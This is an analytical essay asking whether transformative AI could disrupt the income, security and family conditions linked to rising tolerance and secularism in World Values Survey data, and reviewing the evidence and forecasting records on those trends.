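# Would transformative AI break the material drivers behind recent changes in values?

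## The value trends, the conditions linked to them and what AI could change

Over the past century, many societies have become more tolerant, more secular and more willing to care about strangers. Surveys have tracked the change since about 1980, mostly by asking people about homosexuality, divorce, religion, raising children and the role of women. A *value trend* is a change, sustained over decades, in what a population says or shows it values. Much research links these trends to conditions such as income, safety and family structure. A *material driver* is a condition that researchers think causes a value trend.

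Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It could alter several material drivers of values at once. If it did, a forecast that simply extends the last forty years of survey results would be poorly supported. How poorly depends partly on how values have changed so far, and those changes are more complicated than the phrase "more tolerant" suggests.

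### How researchers measure values

The main source is the World Values Survey, a research programme that has surveyed people in dozens of countries since 1981, using much the same questionnaire in rounds, or "waves", of about six years. National samples represent the adult population and average about 1,200 people. Researchers combine the answers into indices. One of the most widely used indices measures *emancipative values*, meaning support for free choice, equality of opportunity, gender equality and a public voice. The political scientist Christian Welzel builds this index from twelve questions in four groups in the *Online Appendix* to *Freedom Rising* (2013).

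| Part of the index | What interviewers ask | Answers that raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which qualities children should learn at home | Naming independence and imagination; leaving out obedience |
| Equality | Whether men have more right to scarce jobs, whether university matters more for a boy, whether men make better political leaders | Disagreement |
| Choice | Whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always") | High ratings |
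| Voice | Which aims the country should put first | More say in government decisions, freedom of speech, more say at work and in the community |

Welzel converts every answer to a number between 0 and 1, averages the three answers in each part, and then averages the four parts. A rating *r* on the ten-point scale becomes (*r* − 1)/9, so a 7 for homosexuality counts as 0.67. For example, a respondent might want children to learn independence and obedience but not mention imagination (autonomy 0.33). She flatly rejects the statements about jobs and university but strongly agrees that men make better leaders (equality 0.67). She rates homosexuality 7, abortion 4 and divorce 10 (choice 0.67), and she picks free speech as a second priority and neither of the other two aims (voice 0.17). Her overall index is 0.46.

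Someone with quite different opinions could also score 0.46. Welzel accepts this. He claims that the combination of the twelve items is meaningful and has consequences, but not that the items reflect one underlying attitude. A country's score can therefore stay the same while its components move in opposite directions.

*Secularism* ordinarily means a smaller role for religion in people's lives and in the rules they live by. Welzel's index of secular values is much broader. Only three of its twelve items concern religion. They cover how important it is to people, how often they attend services, and whether they call themselves religious. The other nine cover national pride, respect for authority, wanting to make one's parents proud, confidence in the army, police and courts, and whether fare-dodging, tax cheating and bribe-taking are ever justifiable. A devout person who distrusts the police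 and thinks tax cheating is sometimes justifiable therefore gains points for secularity. The religious items alone are a safer basis for claims about religion.

*Tolerance* is a willingness to let people live in ways one does not share or even like. The justifiability questions measure it imperfectly, since a person can disapprove of divorce and still want it to be legal. Another standard question, about which groups people would not want as neighbours, measures it better.

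*Moral universalism* is the hardest of the four to find in the data. It means giving strangers and outsiders the same moral weight as family, friends and compatriots, and none of the twenty-four items in Welzel's two indices measures this. Researchers have to use related measures, such as trust in people in general or attitudes to immigrants. Neither tolerance nor universalism should be used as a proxy for the other, because someone may be happy with a gay couple next door but indifferent to a famine abroad. The surveys are therefore much better evidence for a trend in tolerance than for a trend in universalism.

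All of this is also self-reported. In the Greek survey of 2025, 92% of respondents said they always or usually vote, but official turnout in the national election of June 2023 was 53%. People adjust their answers towards what seems respectable, and that has changed too. In *Cultural Evolution*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart describes acceptance of gay people and of gender equality as growing slowly at first, as younger generations replaced older ones, and then much faster once the new norms looked dominant and the pressure to conform began to favour them. Some of the recent change in survey answers may be conformity. That is still a change in what a society rewards and punishes, but it could prove shallower than a change in conviction.

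### How far values have moved

Attitudes to homosexuality show the largest and best documented change. In 1984, one in three Dutch people, majorities in Spain and Great Britain, and three-quarters of Americans thought homosexuality "never or rarely justified" (Our World in Data, 2025). In all four countries, a shrinking minority now holds this view. "Never or rarely" covers answers from 1 to 4 on a ten-point scale, and each figure is dated to the last year of its survey wave, so the interviews may have taken place earlier (Our World in Data, *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified*, 2025).

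Answers to other questions have moved in the same direction by different amounts. UK Values' *News & comment* reports very large shifts in Britain on casual sex, abortion, euthanasia and divorce. Acceptance of suicide rose modestly, with 6% of Britons calling it justifiable in 1981 and 16% in 2022. The British public also has some of the most positive attitudes to immigration of any country in the comparison. Those attitudes are about the closest measure in these data of concern for outsiders.

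Inglehart reports that religious practice and belief have declined in virtually every advanced industrial society over the past half-century. He also finds that more people hold traditional religious views than ever before, because secular societies have few children and many religious ones have two or three times as many as they need to replace their populations. The trend within countries and the trend in the world's population can run in opposite directions for a long time, so forecasts of religious change should state which trend they cover.

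### The trends in 2025 and 2026

No complete global update exists yet. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The European Values Study, its sister project, began its own round in December 2025, with most countries following during 2026, according to its *Survey 2026*. For now, the only updates are results from individual countries and polls with different questions.

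Greece is one of the first countries with published results. The research organisation diaNEOsis, which also ran the 2017 Greek survey, questioned 1,200 people in March and April 2025. The figures below come from its *World Values Survey* (2026).

| Greek respondents | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Would not want homosexuals as neighbours | about 33% | 19.2% |
| Importance of God in their lives (out of 10) | 8.1 | 7.0 |
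| Men should have priority when jobs are scarce | about 37% | 27.2% |
| University matters more for a boy than for a girl | 8% | 16% |
| Approve of a strong leader free of parliament and elections | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| Approve of military government | 5.8% | 14.5% |
| Most people are trustworthy | about 8% | 14.2% |

Greeks became more tolerant of gay people, less religious and somewhat more trusting, but also friendlier to authoritarian rule. Approval of democracy as a way of governing fell by 7 points to about 90%, and was lower, at around 83%, among people aged 18 to 35. Within the equality part of Welzel's index, two of the three items moved in opposite directions. The index has no item on strong leaders or soldiers in government, so it would not capture the political shift. With 1,200 respondents, sampling error is roughly three points either way, and most of these changes are well outside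 it. However, the 2025 round mixed household interviews with an online panel, and people may answer more frankly online than in person.

Polls on homosexuality show wide gaps between rich countries and some decline in acceptance. Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) draws on interviews from the first half of 2025. In that survey, about 39% of Americans called homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 47% of Israelis, 34% of Hungarians and 30% of Greeks, according to myGwork's *39% of Americans view homosexuality as morally wrong, international survey reveals* (2026). Gay Express' *A World Apart* gives 5% for Sweden and Germany, 9% for France and the United Kingdom, 15% for Argentina and 17% for Japan. Disapproval in Sweden and Germany can hardly fall further, so a flat trend there in the 2030s would mean little.

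These are snapshots, but Ipsos (2025) tracked change by comparing its survey of 19,028 adults in 26 countries with earlier editions. Majorities still backed laws against discrimination, but support had slipped on several LGBT+ issues. The survey ran online and mostly left out people over 74, so the very old can't explain the decline. It could be a *period effect*, a response to current events that affects all generations at once, or the start of a longer trend, and a couple of years of polling isn't enough to tell which.

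Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) take a longer view in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They mainly wanted to test whether language models know how national cultures have changed, which required a reliable record of the changes. They placed 40 countries on a two-dimensional map for each wave between about 1999 and 2023. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which prioritise economic and physical safety, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, participation and quality of life. For each country, they divided the straight-line distance between its first and last positions by the total distance it had travelled. The result is 1 for a country that never changed direction and close to 0 for one that ended near where it began.

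Ten countries moved in a clear direction, among them Germany, Brazil, Turkey and Thailand. Six doubled back (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), and four hardly moved. The paths of the other twenty, including the United States, China and Australia, could not be classified because the survey samples were too small or the turns too slight. Daryani and colleagues note that nearly every country still drifted towards the secular and self-expression ends over the whole period. The general trend is real, but only a quarter of the countries in this sample demonstrably followed it in a roughly straight line. This is a reason for caution about extrapolating the trend, even before considering AI.

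### Divergence between countries

Countries have grown further apart on several values since 1981, whereas they should have grown more alike if rising wealth and global media were moving every society toward the same values. *World Value Drift*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, discusses an analysis of 40 World Values Survey questions, with 406,185 respondents in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread between national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Publics in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became steadily more emancipative, while averages in Asia and Africa changed little.

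Part of this is a difference in speed. Canada and Hong Kong both went from about $25,000 of output per person in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rated justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half even though both became more liberal. Other countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who wanted children to learn obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

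The growing spread also appears in a fixed group of 33 countries followed from the 1990s to the 2010s, so it is not an artefact of more varied countries joining the survey. The widening has slowed, though. Most of it on the fastest-moving questions came before the fifth wave, in the mid-2000s.

Countries with similar incomes have held similar values throughout the four decades, and no other characteristic has predicted similarity as well. But geography has become a stronger predictor over time, as neighbours have grown more alike and regions have grown apart. Within Asia and within Africa, richer countries do not hold reliably more distinctive values than poorer ones. *World Value Drift* suggests that elites outside the West are probably much closer to the Western trend and that the rest of their societies will eventually follow. This may be right, but the post offers no data on elites, and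 forty years is a long time for such a lag to last. It is safer to conclude that prosperity raises emancipative values much more in some settings than in others, which makes it harder to predict the effect of a far larger rise in prosperity.

### The conditions linked to the trends

Researchers connect the trends to five broad conditions.

- Prosperity: publics in rich countries, above all in the West, tend to hold more emancipative values than publics in poor ones.
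- Security: Inglehart points to fast growth, welfare states and the absence of war between major powers after 1945, which let a generation grow up taking survival for granted.
- The usefulness of people's work and skills: emancipative values are stronger where education and technology give ordinary people more means to act on their own choices.
- Family structure: societies that depend less on clans, extended families and marriage between relatives tend to treat strangers more like insiders.
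- Markets and cities: both bring people into regular dealings with strangers, and in the Greek survey of 2025 city dwellers were three times as likely as rural people to trust others (16.9% against 5.3%).

As countries grew richer during the twentieth century, they usually also became safer, better educated and more urban, and families became smaller. Because these conditions mostly changed together, it is difficult to tell which of them changed people's values, and therefore to predict what would happen to values if a new technology raised some of them and lowered others.

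### Where AI comes in

AI is transformative if its consequences match those of the Industrial Revolution, which moved most of the workforce in industrial countries out of farming and raised incomes many times over. It need not have a particular design or resemble a human mind.

As of the end of 2026, AI has not done anything on that scale, though its abilities are advancing fast. The best systems complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Hundreds of millions of people use language models every day, as Daryani and colleagues note. Most working-age adults still live from wages, however, and awareness of AI is uneven. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) examined provisional Wave 8 data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, whose interviews began in 2024 or 2025. Of these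 people, 4,730 had never heard of AI. Of the 33,803 who gave a verdict, 57% thought AI was good for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was optimism about science and technology in general. Countries with more religious and traditional publics were the most favourable, so enthusiasm for AI does not simply accompany emancipative values.

Before the current generation of language models, Inglehart expected programs to replace lawyers, doctors, scientists and programmers as well as factory workers. He thought an "Artificial Intelligence Society" could abolish poverty and lengthen lives. But he argued that, left to market forces alone, it would also send nearly all the gains to the people at the very top, eliminate secure, well-paid jobs and erode the cultural openness of the post-war decades. On his account, AI could raise total wealth while lowering most people's sense of security.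 Wealth and the sense of security had risen together for most of the period in which the surveys recorded growing tolerance.

The question here is what people living after transformative AI are likely to value, which is separate from whether those values would be better. Our World in Data calls the falling disapproval of homosexuality good news, and diaNEOsis calls the growing preference for educating boys regressive. Both are moral judgements about measured trends, and someone could reject them and still accept the data.

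## The argument that extrapolation will fail, and what it means for a driver to break

Anyone who extends a value trend into the future assumes that whatever has been driving the trend will keep driving it in the same way. The argument that this assumption will fail after transformative AI has four premises.

1. Material conditions, such as income, safety and family structure, caused much of the change in values.
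2. Transformative AI will push those conditions far outside their historical range, or pull apart conditions that used to move together.
3. People's values will respond to the new conditions.
4. No other cause will keep the trends on their present course.

If all four are true, forecasters cannot simply assume that values will keep changing at the old rate. Tolerance might fall, level off or rise faster than before. To predict a return to the values of 1900, someone would also have to show which conditions AI will change, in which direction, and how strongly values respond to each.

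The argument could fail in several ways. Ideas, laws and religious movements may have caused most of the change in values, in which case an economic upheaval is no special reason to expect a break. People may keep the values they grew up with whatever happens later, so that the trends continue for decades. Or schools, courts and AI systems may go on teaching today's values after the original conditions have gone. The argument could also be partly right. If material conditions account for half of the rise in tolerance, only half of the forecast loses its support.

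The political scientists Inglehart and Welzel, who have done most to link values to material conditions, already accept much of this argument. In *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), they reject the idea that modernisation moves societies in one direction indefinitely. In their account, the move from farming to industry made people more secular and more accepting of bureaucratic authority. Only the later move to services and knowledge work made them care more about self-expression and individual autonomy. A change in the type of economy has therefore already redirected value change once. They also think economic collapse can undo the process, citing Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain in the Great Depression and most of the Soviet successor states in the 1990s.

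Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future Is Democratic*, is more confident about the long run. He compares recent illiberal moods to eddies in a larger current driven by rising living standards, longer lives, smaller families and more education. But he writes that there is no guarantee values will keep moving in an emancipatory direction. He could accept that values follow conditions and still reject the argument that extrapolation will fail, by denying that AI will change those conditions so much.

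### Four ways a driver can break

A material driver can stop supporting a trend in four ways.

- *Saturation*: the driver goes on rising but has little further effect on values. A brighter lamp helps someone read until the page is well lit, and after that more light makes no difference.
- *Reversal*: the driver moves back towards its earlier level and values move back with it. A family that stopped comparing supermarket prices after a pay rise starts again when the main earner loses the job.
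- *Decoupling*: conditions that used to change together come apart. A big-city salary used to mean living near a big city, until remote work made salary a poorer guide to where someone lives.
- *Outweighing*: the old driver still works, but a new cause has a larger effect. A household burns less gas in a mild winter, but its bill still goes up if the price of gas doubles.

AI could plausibly do any of these. Extreme wealth might have no more effect on values than moderate wealth does. Mass unemployment could reverse the driver by making life feel precarious again. National income could soar while most people's work lost its value. An AI system that talks to people every day might influence them more than their income does.

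It can be hard to tell which of the four has happened, even afterwards. Take *postmaterialist values*, Inglehart's term for ranking self-expression and free speech above economic and physical safety. Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, reported that the shift towards these values had tapered off in six West European countries. The two youngest generations were no more postmaterialist than the generations just before them, although the economies had continued to grow. This looks like saturation, but Inglehart attributed it to welfare cuts, high youth unemployment and rising inequality, which had left most people with little or no gain in real income. If he is right, economic growth was no longer bringing the security that it used to.

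The two diagnoses lead to different forecasts. Suppose that AI makes Western Europe much richer and everyone shares in the gains. Values will hardly move if the effect of wealth on them has saturated, but the old shift should resume if growth had merely stopped making people more secure. *After Postmaterialism... a Comment*, a defence of Inglehart's theory, states that young people should be more postmaterialist than their elders only if they grew up in substantially more secure circumstances.

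There is also some evidence on outweighing from Welzel, who examined countries whose rulers promote nationalism and religion to build a culture of allegiance. Education and access to information were still associated with more emancipative values there, but less strongly. He concludes that such campaigns slow the trend without stopping it. But the campaigns relied on the schools, broadcasters and censors of the past few decades, so we can infer little from his finding about what much more effective persuasion would do.

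### A worked example

In this invented example, a value index running from 0 to 1 is 0.30 in a country with an income of $3,000 per head and 0.55 in a country with $60,000. The second country is twenty times as rich, which is about 1.30 tenfold steps (log₁₀ 20), so the index gains 0.25 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.19, for each tenfold rise in income. These index levels are plausible. The latest real scores on Welzel's index in the appendix to *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a critique of his forecasts, include 0.24 for Pakistan, 0.44 for Mexico and 0.45 for Singapore.

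If the richer country became a thousand times richer, which is three more tenfold steps, the index should reach 0.55 + 3 × 0.19, or about 1.13. But the index has a maximum of 1, so the line must bend before income reaches about $13 million per head. At 2% annual growth, the country would need about 270 years to reach that income, too long to matter for a forecast of the next few decades, but at 30% it would need only about 21 years.

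The two data points don't show where the bend comes, or even which line to extend. A line that is straight in dollars, gaining 0.0044 for every extra $1,000, fits both countries just as well and reaches the maximum at about $163,000 per head. Data from middle-income countries could show which line fits better within the observed range, but not what happens beyond it.

Real forecasting formulas have the same problem. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) predicted values five years ahead on an axis from survival to self-expression values, which runs from roughly −2 to +2. Their formula added about 0.03 points for every extra $1,000 of income per head. This is harmless for small changes in income, but if income rose from $60,000 to $600,000, the formula would add about 17 points to a scale about four points long.

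Decoupling makes things worse, because forecasts can go wrong even when the index stays well within its limits. Suppose that both national income per head (*Y*) and typical earnings (*E*) affect the index:

index = 0.55 + *a* × log₁₀(*Y*/*Y*₀) + *b* × log₁₀(*E*/*E*₀)

Here *Y*₀ and *E*₀ are today's levels, *a* is the gain from a tenfold rise in national income, and *b* is the gain from a tenfold rise in earnings. If income and earnings have always risen in proportion to each other, we can estimate only the sum, *a* + *b* = 0.19, from the surveys, because any split between the two fits equally well.

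| What drives the index | *a* | *b* | Index if both rise tenfold | Index if income rises tenfold and earnings fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income alone | 0.19 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Both equally | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Typical earnings alone | 0 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

As long as income and earnings rise together, all three versions forecast 0.74, so even a long run of accurate forecasts would not show which is correct. Once they stop rising together, the forecast could be anything from 0.36 to 0.74. The original line gives the lower figure for a country with $6,000 per head. The range would be wider if one of the two conditions could lower the index. More surveys of the usual kind would not narrow the range, and researchers would need cases in which income and earnings moved separately.

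Inglehart and Welzel faced this problem when they tried to separate the effect of economic development from that of cultural heritage, meaning a country's membership of a group such as Protestant Europe or Latin America. Heritage alone accounted for 53% of the differences between countries on the survival/self-expression axis, economic factors alone for 76%, and the two together for 79%. They calculated that development explains between 26% and 76% of the differences, depending on how much of the overlap is attributed to it. They took the midpoint, 51%, and admitted that this was a very crude solution. That figure is also a share of the differences between countries, so it doesn't measure how much growth would change values within one country.

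### How long trends usually last

A cruder way to forecast, which forecasters call an *outside view*, is to ignore causes and look at how long past social trends lasted. Modern mass democracy is roughly two centuries old, which is not very long by this standard. Several Greek city-states had something close to democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. Witch trials spread quickly through Europe in the sixteenth century and had almost ended by the early eighteenth. The surveys of values cover less than half a century, so the length of the record alone is weak evidence that the trends are permanent.

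Other trends have lasted. Christianity, Islam and states all spread and are still here after well over a thousand years. The claim that trends have "often" reversed could be true if half of them reversed or if one in twenty did, and nobody has measured which is closer. A fair count would have to start with particular times and places, list every trend that historians of the period mention, and only then check which ones survived. For the late Roman Empire, the list would include both the rise of Christianity and the much less durable cult of the sun god Sol Invictus. Even this count would be biased, because short-lived movements leave fewer traces and historians would miss many of them.

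It is also unclear which past trends are the right comparison. If industrial prosperity causes tolerance, tolerance might be expected to last about as long as industrial prosperity does, and the witch trials are irrelevant. The choice of comparison therefore depends, again, on what causes the trends. The outside view is a good reason not to be nearly certain that the value trends will continue for centuries, but it is not enough to estimate how likely they are to reverse.

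### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of values have a track record, and parts of it are impressive. Inglehart made the best-known forecast in 1971, after surveys in six West European countries. Among people aged 65 or over, "materialists", who put economic and physical safety first, outnumbered postmaterialists by more than twelve to one. Among people under 25, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists. Inglehart predicted that the whole population would shift through *cohort replacement*, as older generations died and generations raised differently replaced them. Critics replied that the young would become more materialist as they aged.

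Inglehart checked the results himself in 2008. Materialists in the six countries had outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, a materialist lead of three to one had become a postmaterialist lead of two to one. Generations had not become more materialist with age, and most had become slightly more postmaterialist. The forecast had succeeded over 35 years, and this also supported the theory about causes behind it, since a survey taken in 1970 could not show a trend to extend. But the forecast depended on people who had already grown up in post-war security, and nobody can yet survey the generation that will grow up after transformative AI.

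In their 2005 study, Inglehart and Welzel instead predicted each country's position on the map of values that Daryani and colleagues later used. Their formula used income per head, the share of workers in industry or services, years under communist rule and cultural heritage. For 64 countries surveyed around 2000, the predictions were off by an average of about 0.36 points on each axis. For the twelve countries that no earlier survey wave had covered, the average error was 0.34. Guessing the midpoint of every survey question would have given an error of 1.43, and guessing the average country's position every time would have given 0.99.

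The test was somewhat easier than it sounds, because Inglehart and Welzel appear to have estimated some of the formula's weights from the same 64 countries whose positions they then predicted. Only the heritage scores came from earlier surveys. With so few inputs, this probably made the predictions look only a little more accurate. They also published predictions for 122 countries in 2005–06, before the interviews took place, and invited other researchers to test them.

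A bigger limitation is that a country's position is much easier to forecast than how it will change. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel report that countries' scores in one survey wave correlate with their scores in the next at 0.95 on the survival/self-expression axis and 0.92 on the traditional/secular axis. Someone can therefore correctly predict that Sweden will be more secular than Pakistan in five years while knowing almost nothing about where either country is heading.

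Change outside the established democracies has been a harder test. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* compares the first and latest surveys, at least fifteen years apart, in 29 countries that were not fully free in 1995. Their average score for emancipative values rose from 0.35 to 0.36. Colombia gained 0.14 and Brazil 0.09, but Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each lost 0.09. China fell from 0.41 to 0.39, although its economy was growing by about 10% a year in the mid-2000s. An economy growing at that rate becomes five times larger in 17 years, which would add 0.13 to the index on the invented line above.

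Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022), in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, replied that values had been rising under both democracies and autocracies, though more steeply under democracies. Part of their evidence comes from surveys since 1990, smoothed and weighted by population. For their longer series, which start in 1960, they treat differences between age groups in a recent survey as a record of the past, so the answers of today's 70-year-olds stand in for public opinion decades ago.

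The critics object that this method builds in the rising trend it is supposed to find. It counts every difference between young and old as a lasting difference between generations, then adds a small increase for each passing year, so it could show a fall only where young people scored clearly below their elders. It turns declines measured by surveys in countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan into rises. It also implies that Iranians became more progressive on women's rights and democracy during the first decade of the Islamic Republic, and that Rwandans did so during the civil war and genocide of the 1990s. Surveys taken at the time are better evidence, and outside the established democracies they show at most a weak rise.

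Welzel also used the index to forecast political change. He expects a country to become more democratic if its people's values are more emancipative than its institutions, and less democratic if the reverse is true. His successes include Chile, Hungary, the Philippines and Uruguay, which all had autocratic governments in the 1970s or 1980s and later became democracies. But the earlier values are again estimates projected backwards, because nobody had run these surveys in any of the four countries before 1981. The critics point out that the first surveys in the Philippines and Uruguay date from 1996.

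The critics ran a test on data that Welzel could not have seen when he designed the index. They took each country's values and level of democracy in 2013 and then followed its ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties.

| Predicted change after 2013 | Countries | Moved as predicted | No change | Moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
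| More democratic | 37 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| Less democratic | 40 | 13 | 21 | 6 |

The predictions explained about 1% of the variation in what happened. Ratings were falling worldwide, which made the predictions of decline easier to get right. Welzel's mechanism works over generations, though, so seven or eight years is a short test. Welzel and colleagues do find that governments moved towards their people's values between 1980 and 2010, but that analysis again relies on values projected backwards. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise (2026)* argues that older, more historical theories would have warned of democratic backsliding, but it accepts that few people predicted it, so the forecasting record of those theories is still weak.

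All this concerns the step from values to politics. A failure at that step does not show that forecasts of values are wrong, but it matters to anyone inferring future laws or institutions from future survey answers.

Forecasters might hope to do better with a language model, which has learned from far more material than a four-input formula can use. Daryani and colleagues tested four leading models of mid-2026 (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on the recent history of their 40 countries. They gave each model a country and a year and asked it to estimate what share of adults would choose each answer to ten standard questions about values. They then plotted the estimates on the same map as the real survey results.

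The models' estimates of where countries stand were roughly right. When the question named no year, their average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 units, on a map where a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre. But the estimates were out of date, matching surveys taken an average of 4.5 to 7 years before each country's latest one. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the models captured a median of only 45% to 68% of the change.

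Daryani and colleagues tested whether the models had reproduced the timing of each country's changes by shuffling the order of the changes each model had described. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, the shuffled sequence matched the surveys about as well as the original, so those models had mostly reproduced the general drift towards secular and self-expression values. Six countries had reversed direction, which gave 24 cases across the four models. Although these reversals had already happened, the models reproduced them in only four cases, two for Japan and one each for Indonesia and Jordan.

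## Whether prosperity causes the values or follows them

The first premise is that material conditions caused much of the change in values. Income is a good place to start testing this, because historians have estimated incomes for many countries back to the nineteenth century, and because AI could change incomes enormously.

People in rich countries tend to hold more emancipative and more secular values. Welzel and Inglehart (2008), in *Democracy as Human Empowerment*, compared countries by their *action resources*, meaning the material means, skills and connections that let ordinary people act on their own choices. Action resources accounted for 80% of the differences between countries in self-expression values, which combine support for free speech and a public voice, willingness to sign petitions, acceptance of homosexuality, a feeling of control over one's life, and trust in people.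 The link remained strong after they allowed for the share of Protestants in each country, because Protestantism might have made some countries both rich and liberal. Stolz (2020) points to a worldwide negative correlation between religiosity and the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

But prosperity need not be the cause. Tolerant societies might grow faster, for instance because they let more women into paid work, or something in a country's distant past might have made it both rich and tolerant. The correlation could even be a coincidence of geography. Suppose industry and tolerance both began in north-western Europe, for unrelated reasons, and each spread outwards at its own pace. Countries near the starting point would now have much more of both than distant countries, so the two would correlate strongly even though neither had affected the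 other.

Thornton (2006), writing about the history of the family, calls a closely related mistake "reading history sideways". Scholars in the 1700s and 1800s compared different societies at one moment and treated the differences as stages through which every society passes. In his view, this produced the myth of a great transformation in family life. Anyone who compares Pakistan's values with Canada's today and concludes that Pakistan's will move toward Canada's as it gets richer is also reading history sideways.

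### Income and democracy within countries

A better method is to follow the same countries over time. The largest debate of this kind is about democracy, for which records go back much further than any survey of values. The debate is still relevant to values because modernisation theorists such as Inglehart and Welzel think development changes people's values, and the new values then lead to democracy.

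Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, used data on up to 150 countries between 1960 and 2000. They scored democracy from 0 to 1 and estimated this formula at five-year intervals:

democracy = *α* × earlier democracy + *γ* × ln(earlier income per head) + country effect + year effect

The country effect absorbs whatever stays constant about a country, such as its colonial past, and the year effect absorbs whatever happens everywhere at once. The remaining income effect, *γ*, measures whether a country becomes more democratic than usual after it becomes richer than usual. It therefore depends on whether Colombia becomes more democratic relative to other countries when its income rises relative to theirs, not on whether the United States is more democratic than Colombia.

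Without country effects, the coefficient on log income (*γ*) was 0.072. Because democracy tends to persist (*α* was 0.706), the effect builds up over time, and doubling a country's income would eventually raise its democracy score by 0.072 × ln 2 ÷ (1 − 0.706), or about 0.17. That is about a third of the 0.5 gap between the United States and Colombia at the time. With country effects, *γ* fell to 0.010 and the long-run gain from doubling income fell to about 0.01.

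This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.035, so the original 0.072 still lies just within the usual margin of two standard errors. But Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results in many other ways. They used countries' past savings rates, and then the incomes of their trading partners, to isolate changes in income that politics was unlikely to have caused. Neither method showed that income raises democracy. Years of schooling had no detectable effect either. The countries that grew most between 1900 and 2000 also did not become more democratic than the rest, though this comparison covered only 37 countries.

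Over 500 years, however, income and democracy are correlated again. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is because societies took different paths at a few critical moments, some towards wealth and democracy and others towards poverty and dictatorship. For former colonies, the critical moment was European colonisation. Among these countries, the correlation disappears once they allow for the date of independence, early limits on rulers' power, and population density in 1500, which influenced how Europeans colonised a place. They admit that income might instead cause democracy, but over more than a century.

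Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, replied with data on all sovereign countries from 1820 to 2000, a period that began when hardly any were democratic. He too included country and year effects, but found a large effect of income. He argues that the earlier century-long analysis used too few countries and too few observations of each.

| Data | Country effects included | Long-run gain in democracy (0 to 1) from doubling income |
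|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 1960–2000 | No | 0.17 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 1960–2000 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Boix, 1820–2000 | Yes | 0.14 |

Boix's own figure is 0.2, but that treats a doubling of income as a full unit of log income, when it is about 0.69 of a unit. Even the lower, corrected figure is close to what the simple comparison between countries suggested.

The two results are partly compatible, because Boix also finds a weaker effect after 1945. One reason he gives is that growth has no further effect on the level of democracy in countries that are already rich and democratic. Some of this saturation comes from the scale, since a country with the top score can't rise any further. His other reason is the behaviour of great powers, as the United States and the Soviet Union both propped up friendly dictators after the Second World War. Between 1850 and 1940, 52% of countries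 with incomes above $3,500 per head were democracies. After the war, democracies became a majority only above $5,500.

*Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the original method was bound to make the effect of income look insignificant. Causation may also run the other way, from democracy to income. *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% in the long run, but Boix found that past democracy did not predict later income.

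Even if Boix is right, his result only weakly supports the claim that income changes values, because his explanation doesn't require anyone to become more tolerant. He argues that the rich in a wealthy country accept elections because they have less to lose from redistribution and can move their money abroad if taxes rise.

### Which came first

Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, measured values directly by combining surveys from 1990 to 2014 in 109 countries. They used a statistical method to group questions that people tend to answer similarly. One group measured the importance of religion in people's lives, and another measured tolerance of homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide. They then used the answers of people born in each decade to represent that decade. This gave them a series for each country covering up to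 a century, which they compared with historical income.

Ruck and colleagues found that secularisation came before economic growth. A rise of one standard deviation in a country's secularisation score went with an extra $1,000 of income per head ten years later, $2,800 after twenty years and $5,000 after thirty. Past income did not predict later secularisation. Tolerance predicted growth even better, and once they included it, secularisation had almost no predictive power of its own. They conclude that economic growth did not cause secularisation in the past.

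That conclusion is too strong for the method, which uses people's answers in 1990 or 2010 to estimate values in earlier decades, when nobody surveyed them. Critics found the same weakness in Welzel's reconstructed series. Ruck and colleagues checked that the gaps between generations usually stay constant from one survey to the next, which is reassuring. But the gaps would also stay constant if prosperity had made every generation more secular at the same time, and then the series would miss the change. They acknowledge that their scores would match a survey from the period only if events at the time had no effect on values.

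The reconstructed secularisation series is also so smooth that each decade's score can be predicted almost perfectly from the score two decades earlier, which leaves very little for income to explain. Income fluctuates much more, so there is more for secularisation to predict. This difference alone could make secularisation appear to change first. Ruck and colleagues also accept that something else may have caused both changes and affected religion sooner.

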